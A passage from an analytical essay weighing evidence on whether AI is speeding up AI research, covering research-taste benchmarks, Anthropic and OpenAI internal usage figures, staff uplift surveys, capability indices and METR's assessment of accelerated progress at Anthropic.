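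There is evidence that an agent's skill at coding tasks can differ from its skill at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper, studied coding agents that edit their own code. Such systems usually keep the versions with the highest benchmark scores, on the assumption that these will also produce the best successors. The paper found that agents' scores did not match their potential for further improvement, so it judged each agent by how well its descendants performed. By that measure, an agent that scores 45% and whose successors score 60% would be a better starting point than one that scores 50% and whose successors score 52%.

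A cleaner test would give an old agent and its improved successor the same starting code and computing budget, and compare how much each improved the code. Anthropic's optimisation test has this form, and its later models do far better. But people and more computation also helped make those models, so we can't tell from the rise from 3 to 52 how much of the gain came from Claude's own work on its successors.

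## Tests of research judgment

A common objection to short timelines is that research taste, not coding, determines the pace of AI research. An agent that is excellent at rewriting training code still needs someone to decide which changes are worth trying. At OpenAI, deciding what to do is only a small part of agents' work, so people may still be supplying the skill that matters most.

### Why taste matters more as coding gets cheaper

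Suppose Ana and Ben each have enough chips for 40 experiments a month, but time to write the code for only 10. Ben is better at choosing experiments.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that lead to an improvement | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| Improvements a month, coding by hand | 1 | 3 |
| Improvements a month, with AI writing the code | 4 | 12 |

Once AI writes the code, both can keep their chips busy all month, and even faster coding adds nothing. Ana could then catch up with Ben only by getting three times as many chips or by learning to choose as well as he does. (In practice, both success rates would fall as Ana and Ben used up their best ideas.)

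*TastyBench*, a LessWrong post, describes research taste as a multiplier on compute. It also separates strategic taste (choosing what problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to tackle it). Researchers have made much more progress in measuring tactical taste.

### Anthropic's 129 moments

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had suggested the better step.

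Anthropic's best model in November 2025, Opus 4.5, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won about 20% of those comparisons. If Mythos Preview's win rates on the two sets held generally, researchers would have to go wrong in over two-thirds of their decisions for it to win more than half of all comparisons.

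Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. A Claude judge might also favour reasoning that resembles its own, although the 20% result suggests that it didn't prefer Claude's suggestions regardless of quality.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same kind of unfair comparison. But with only 129 moments, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points by chance.

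### TasteVal

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project reported a preliminary finding by P-Zero Research that Opus 5 had about the same research taste as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero published the full evaluation in October.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The tested model proposes experiments, a coding agent based on Opus 4.8 runs them, and the tested model interprets the results. Human experts use the same coding agent, so their programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

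The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret but published one that they had left out of the test. In that task, the researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on a single chip. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

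The main measure is how much less computation a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computation and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months.

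The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Models' scores, measured as improvement over a deliberately weak solution, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can diverge because scores often rise very little late in an attempt, so a model only slightly better than the expert may reach the expert's final score in half the time. The multiplier is a good measure of how much experiment compute a company could save, but it can overstate the improvement in the research itself.

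Models still have some bad habits. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea halfway through.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most followed a known recipe or combined known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, which shows that a researcher can do very well on these tasks without inventing anything. The result therefore isn't evidence that models are less inventive than people.

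The tasks have an unusually clear measure of success. To test how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts had worked with the scores visible. Opus 5 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the scoring visible and about nine times with it hidden, which suggests that models are getting better at more than raising a visible score.

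TasteVal is the best evidence so far that AI can match experts at tactical taste. It provides little evidence about strategic taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. It also can't show how well a model would choose experiments that occupy thousands of chips for a month.

### Predicting results

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' ability to do this on 1,173 experiments from their main study. Each model read a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores, and predicted the new experiment's score.

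The simplest method is to guess that the score won't change. Perfect prediction is impossible, because repeating the same training run gives slightly different results. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of the simple guess and the best achievable accuracy. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. This progress is much slower than the recent growth in the compute multiplier, so models' improvement at choosing experiments must come partly from something other than better prediction.

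More thinking may also replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance when to stop an experiment. It needed about 1.4 times less experiment compute, though the plausible range includes no improvement. The total cost was 53% higher.

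### Judging and proposing ideas

Models do worse when the standard is expert opinion instead of a measured result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It uses 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions after discussing them. Another researcher would agree with their choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Opus 5 did little better than chance.

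Opus 5 can therefore match experts at running a project and still fail to recognise the proposals they prefer. But expert preference is an unreliable standard. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suggested that both they and the models needed more time.

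In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a library of papers from 2025 and earlier, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and judged these by how closely they matched papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models were much better at identifying the problems that people went on to study than at proposing the same solutions.

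Failing to predict what people will publish isn't necessarily a sign of bad taste, so Zhong and colleagues also asked 11 reviewers to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals scored 58 for presentation, compared with 62 for the papers, and 50 for expected success, compared with 71. The proposals that resembled no 2026 paper scored lowest for expected success, which is evidence against the idea that they were good directions people had missed.

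The study didn't include any of the strongest frontier models. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings. Matching human papers was a poor guide to quality, since Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched them best but received the lowest ratings.

According to Zhong and colleagues, studies by Si and colleagues found that experts initially rated models' ideas above people's, but that this advantage shrank once the ideas were carried out. Ratings of untested proposals may therefore overstate the quality of AI's ideas.

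Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, compared the directions that models would pursue next with those that the papers' authors had suggested, without assuming that people choose correctly. The models often disagreed with the authors in a consistent way, and different models shared some preferences. If those preferences are mistaken, a company that runs thousands of automated researchers could repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

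### The taste multiplier in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how AI will automate its own development, treats taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. It sets this value at 1 for the median researcher at a leading company and about 4 for a top researcher.

This ratio also determines how much better the model's later AI systems are. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the top human researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median. The gaps are measured in multiples, so a ratio of 4 gives the system 4 × 4, or 16, times the top researcher's value per experiment. A ratio of 3 would give it 9 times.

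The estimate began with a survey in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where everyone was as good as the real company's best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first company would progress 6.25 times as fast as the second, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments.

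Lifland later used 3.7, and raised it to 4 after seeing P-Zero's early results. Kokotajlo also uses 4, and their colleague Brendan Halstead uses 4.35. The similar numbers are weak evidence, because the three forecasters work together and the original survey collected eight guesses about a situation nobody has observed.

Salaries are weak evidence for a large gap in ability between researchers. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that pay ranges from around $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers to over $30 million for superstars, and calls vastly superior ability the "naive explanation" for the difference. A small advantage in ability can justify enormous pay when a researcher directs expensive equipment. For a company that spends $10 billion on chips, using them 1% better is worth $100 million.

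How far AI could surpass the best people is even less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement in choosing experiments. Ben already succeeds three times in ten, so avoiding every failure would make him only 3.3 times as successful. The rest would have to come from finding much more valuable experiments, and none of the tests above measures that ability.

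Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent growth rate into the AI Futures Model and kept Kokotajlo's other assumptions. The probability that better taste alone could make AI progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, partly because it assumes that strategic taste improves as quickly as the skills they measured.

They also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model of whether acceleration can sustain itself. If AI directed every experiment, acceleration could sustain itself under most plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it could do so only under more optimistic assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Better taste therefore helps much less in this model while people still do a substantial part of the work.

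### Whether training will supply taste

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what else a superhuman coder might need in order to match the best AI researchers. The times below are how long the remaining research would take people working without AI's help and with a fixed supply of chips.

| What is missing | Probability | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None |
| New training tasks that need no more compute | 25% | 2 years |
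| New training tasks that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

They expected the coder's own help to cut the typical wait to about four months. Anthropic is also open to the possibility that taste is just another skill models will pick up.

The recent growth in TasteVal scores supports this view, especially since AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments. But models that are better at coding don't always have better taste. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models on a test of taste and a standard coding benchmark. GPT-5.5 came eighth in coding and second in taste, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came fifth in coding and tenth in taste. The correlation between the two scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 (almost none) to 0.89 (very strong).

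The main opposing argument, which Paleka makes in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, is that feedback on research ideas is scarce and late. This argument is much stronger for strategic taste than for tactical taste. One of the training tasks Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest is predicting an experiment's result before running it, and any company that runs thousands of small experiments has plenty of examples. Examples of strategic choices are much scarcer, and their results may depend as much on how well people carried out the research as on whether the idea was good.

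Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest training a model on older material and asking it to predict more recent breakthroughs. That would provide many more examples of successful research programmes, but it would mostly teach the model to anticipate people's choices, good or bad.

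## Usage records and staff surveys from inside AI companies

Outsiders can't observe how much AI contributes to building frontier models, so they depend largely on what the companies publish. Anthropic included figures about its staff in *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and a second report with the same main title on 18 November. Many of the figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours that agents ran, which can rise a lot without research going any faster.

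### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80% conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining code comes from programs that generate it automatically. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

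A high share of code written by Claude doesn't prove that engineers work faster. If they spent as long instructing Claude and checking its code as they once spent typing, Claude could write 80% of the code with no gain in speed.

The eightfold rise in code merged per person per day is more informative, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous year, so a few very heavy AI users could account for much of the rise.

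The two figures can be roughly checked against each other. If output per engineer is eight times what it was before AI and Claude wrote 80% of the code, each engineer would still be writing 1.6 times as much as before. That is unlikely for people who have largely stopped typing code, so Claude's true share is probably closer to the leaders' figure of 90%.

AI also tends to use more lines of code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that adjusting for the central estimate, 1.83, would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold and the uplift across a researcher's whole job to about 2. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8. Wordiness probably explains little of that recent growth, because AI already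 wrote most of the code at the start of the period and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

Some of the extra code has little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Claude did more valuable work at Anthropic in April 2026, when it made over 800 fixes to the company's API, the service that lets other programs use Claude. The fixes cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so it didn't free four years of anyone's time for research.

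Lower quality could cancel out some of the gain in quantity. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

### Agent hours and spending

OpenAI measures how long its agents run in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time by one agent. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in October.

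The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they produce, although Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like three additional researchers for every person. If a researcher sets five agents to work on the same bug for eight hours each and keeps the best fix, that counts as five agent-workdays, or 40 hours, for one repair. If a better model fixed the bug alone in an hour, the count would fall to one hour, even though the researcher had the same fix sooner.

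Spending has grown even faster than running time. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Use is very uneven. In August, a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily use of up to $23,000 in the November figures.

Spending can rise simply because researchers switch to a more expensive model or let agents run for longer. High spending is still some evidence of value. At $2,400 a day, a researcher uses about $600,000 worth of AI in a working year, and OpenAI could use the chips for experiments or paying customers instead. But OpenAI's cost is probably lower than the list price, and the researchers don't pay it.

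The amount of text AI produces is an even weaker measure. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase for the company's legal staff was 13-fold, but that doesn't mean they did 13 times as much legal work.

OpenAI also counts experiments, and in August 2026 the number per researcher who ran any was the highest since counting began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its supply of chips had also grown a lot. That same month, it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. In the week after the restrictions began, the chips allocated to one kind of training work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and most of the freed capacity went to other models. The number of experiments can therefore reach a record while researchers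 do less of the most important work.

OpenAI's researchers ask one another for help less often, which may be a simpler sign of progress. Posts to one of the main technical-support channels have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone instead. One team stopped holding its regular help sessions. Unlike running time, the drop in requests suggests that agents have removed a delay, though only one of many.

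### Success on delegated tasks

Success rates are more relevant because they measure whether the agents' work was good. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

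Another Claude model counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Users don't correct mistakes they haven't noticed, so some failed sessions could pass this standard. The Claude judge might also miss the same mistakes as the Claude agent.

OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need. According to The Rundown AI, agents' success without any human intervention changed as follows:

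| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week, so it should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks if success falls with task length as it did in METR's original results. The stricter standard may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's figures exclude any task in which a person stepped in, and some of the agents may have used weaker models. But the gap also fits the earlier finding that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

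The rise is also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents complete 80% of debugging tasks and 20% of all others, and never improve. If debugging grows from 5% to 43% of what researchers delegate, overall success rises from 23% to 46%. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. Better delegation is unlikely to explain all of it, since newer models also do better on tests whose tasks stay the same. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

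Success also varies a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). So some engineering is still too hard for agents to do alone, and their limits aren't only in judgment.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in its September report that it had met its goal of building an AI research intern, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made public in autumn 2025, according to The Information. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

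Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. The metrics in the September report mostly measure how much researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and a task of a few days is several times longer.

This doesn't contradict the announcement, because the definition requires only that the system *can* do such tasks under human direction, and human interns need correcting too. But it makes the milestone much weaker than the name may suggest, because a system that needs help with most day-long tasks can save a researcher a lot of time but can't run a research project alone. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is much closer to what the stronger readings of premise 2 require.

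### Who decides what to do

OpenAI also classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. The list covers deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. AI output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

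OpenAI measured each category in tokens, so the small share that went to planning is weaker evidence than it seems that people still make the decisions. An agent can drop a line of research in one sentence, but the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines. Planning might therefore be a tiny share of agents' output even if they made every important decision.

Staff accounts are more helpful here. In interviews for the November report, staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas. These are recollections about a few ideas, and helping to produce an insight could mean anything from proposing it to running the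 analysis that revealed it.

The same interviewees criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. Somebody has to find the useful parts and throw away the rest, but counts of code and running time don't separate the two. An Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks, they can't work out why, and they realise they have lost track of their own work.

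Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

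This index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, so a large volume of worthless code wouldn't raise it much. However, it depends partly on ratings by Claude, and Claude can lead a task without having chosen it. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did the 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, researchers would be only about 1.35 times as productive. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

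### Staff estimates of their own uplift

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. The answers differ enormously:

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, March 2026 | Value of their work | 2 |
| 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview | 4 |
| Well-informed Anthropic staff, according to Redwood Research | All research labour | Closer to 1.5 than 4 |
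| 101 people surveyed by OpenAI | Staff they would give up for access to agents | About 1.7 (inferred) |
| Anthropic staff speaking informally, November 2026 | Help from internal models | 12 |

Respondents to METR's (2026) survey estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The trial had different participants, but the contrast is a reason to also doubt the survey's estimate that AI made respondents' work twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked at what some respondents had published and suspected that the highest estimates were too high.

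Anthropic's median of 4 comes from a question meant to exclude low-value extra work. Anthropic asked staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. It thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant. METR's developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4 by that gives 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from code output. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows whether Anthropic's researchers make errors of the same size.

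OpenAI asked a less direct, hypothetical question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If this is the most they would give up, and the cut also lasts three months, then six people with agents get about as much done as ten without them, which implies an uplift of about 1.7. At an uplift of 12, a team could lose more than 90% of its members and still get as much done.

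People may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically, and those colleagues have skills that agents lack. Still, asking people what they would give up may make them think harder than asking them for a multiplier. The large gap between the answers to the two questions suggests that the wording matters a great deal.

The estimate of 12, which Cotra reports, is the most recent and has the least evidence behind it. If people's bias stayed the same, the rise from 4 to 12 would mean that uplift tripled between March and November, whatever its true level. But the 4 is the median of a poll, while the 12 comes from informal estimates, and the staff who volunteer those may be the ones AI helps most.

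Companies can also rely too heavily on small surveys. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

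### What the companies choose to publish

Both companies benefit from appearing to have very capable AI. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about what customers can do with better models. Large numbers may also attract investors and new researchers.

But Anthropic also has an incentive to be cautious about announcing that AI has doubled the pace of its progress, because that is a threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August 2026. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

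Companies also have competitive reasons for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Publishing more would let others check the companies' conclusions, but it wouldn't necessarily end the disagreement, because METR could see the evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese laboratories don't appear to have published anything as detailed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code, but that figure covers all of Google, most of which doesn't develop AI models. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the set of ratings by nine contributors to ZGCM-1. The evidence of a large uplift therefore comes mostly from two American companies, and it may not apply to their competitors.

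Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with data access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They could check some of these measures without using Claude as the judge, for instance by having experienced engineers grade a random sample of the tasks Claude supposedly completed.

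## Measurements of whether AI progress has sped up

Premise 3 is about whether models are improving faster than they used to. Agent hours, code and staff estimates don't measure this directly, because they describe how AI companies work. No single benchmark can measure it for long either, because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the models get nearly everything right. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one score and look for a change in its slope.

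### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known score of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. A program gives each model a number for its ability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, then adjusts these numbers to fit the results as closely as possible. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on some of the benchmarks used for each.

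For a closely related index of mathematics questions, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. That is 20 points in about 14 months, or nearly 18 points a year. If that rate doubled, the next 20 points would take about seven months.

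A point on the index has no meaning outside the formula, though, and the scale gets less reliable as benchmarks become too easy. If a is 0.1 per index point, a model 20 points above a question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and a model 40 points above it 98%. A small error in a score near 98% therefore becomes a large error in the estimated ability. An apparent change in slope can come from the choice of benchmarks or the assumed shape of the curve, as well as from the models.

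### Faster progress from reasoning models

In April 2026, Epoch AI used four measures to check whether the pace of AI progress had changed. Three were the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The fourth was based on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each set of results and checked which best predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. On every measure except WeirdML, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line. Two straight lines described the results best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance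 and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as older models.

This acceleration probably had little to do with AI doing research. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and in METR's trial in early 2025, AI still slowed experienced programmers down. More reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer, and the written reasoning itself are likelier causes. Epoch AI lists all three, and they appeared within a few months of one another. So a steeper slope alone isn't evidence for premise 3, since a new training method can also produce one.

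The result is also narrow, because the three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. WeirdML may have shown no change because companies hadn't trained models for its restrictive conditions, or because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Several other upward curves fitted each measure nearly as well as the two lines, so the study couldn't show whether the pace had settled at a new level or was still rising.

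### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a later acceleration comes from an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa notes that they neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models.

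The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. From October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic's public models could be read as showing a single leap with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. Such a leap can temporarily look like an acceleration. If a company normally gains 18 points a year and one unusually good model adds 10 more, that year's gain is about 1.6 times the normal one, even if every later model improves at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out this explanation because they continue the steeper trend. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to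 1.9.

METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. If the company had started to hold models back for longer, using release dates would make the slope look too shallow. For example, a model that staff got in March and customers got in July would be plotted four months late.

The estimate changes considerably with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
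|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range, from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, comes from changing the assumption about the benchmark tasks' relative difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

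Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep and favour the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other developers' scores would then be a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress, which would favour the higher figure.

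METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the later increase is Anthropic catching up with its competitors. The earlier period also includes the release of Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, a little over halfway through. If Anthropic's models then began to improve faster, as Epoch AI found for reasoning models in general, the average for the earlier period could understate the pace at its end. Part of the 1.9 would then be a delayed effect of the new training methods.

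Together, the public figures make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they don't establish that it was twofold. METR's confidence that it was about twofold depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and Brinsa adds that METR's team wasn't unanimous.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company's progress can speed up because it trains bigger models, hires more people, gives researchers more chips, finds a lucky idea or gets help from AI. METR tentatively judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026.

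The firmest part of this judgment is that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR was confident of this, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The extra progress must then have come mostly from better methods. Kaplan later said that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which fits this conclusion.

It is still unclear whether AI, hiring or something else helped Anthropic find better methods faster. METR had data on headcount and staff use of AI, and it asked people what had changed. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and METR had no decisive evidence on this,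 according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by late 2026. This would make sense if a new training method started the speedup and increasingly capable agents then sustained it. But outsiders can't test the explanation because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

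The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If progress is now 2 times as fast as before, the increase is 1, and AI supplied 0.8 of it. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast, so AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. If AI's share were half, the factor would be about 1.3.

AI's direct share could be as low as half, because ruling out training compute still leaves experiment compute as a possible explanation. Tadepalli puts the share below 50% because experiment compute has grown.

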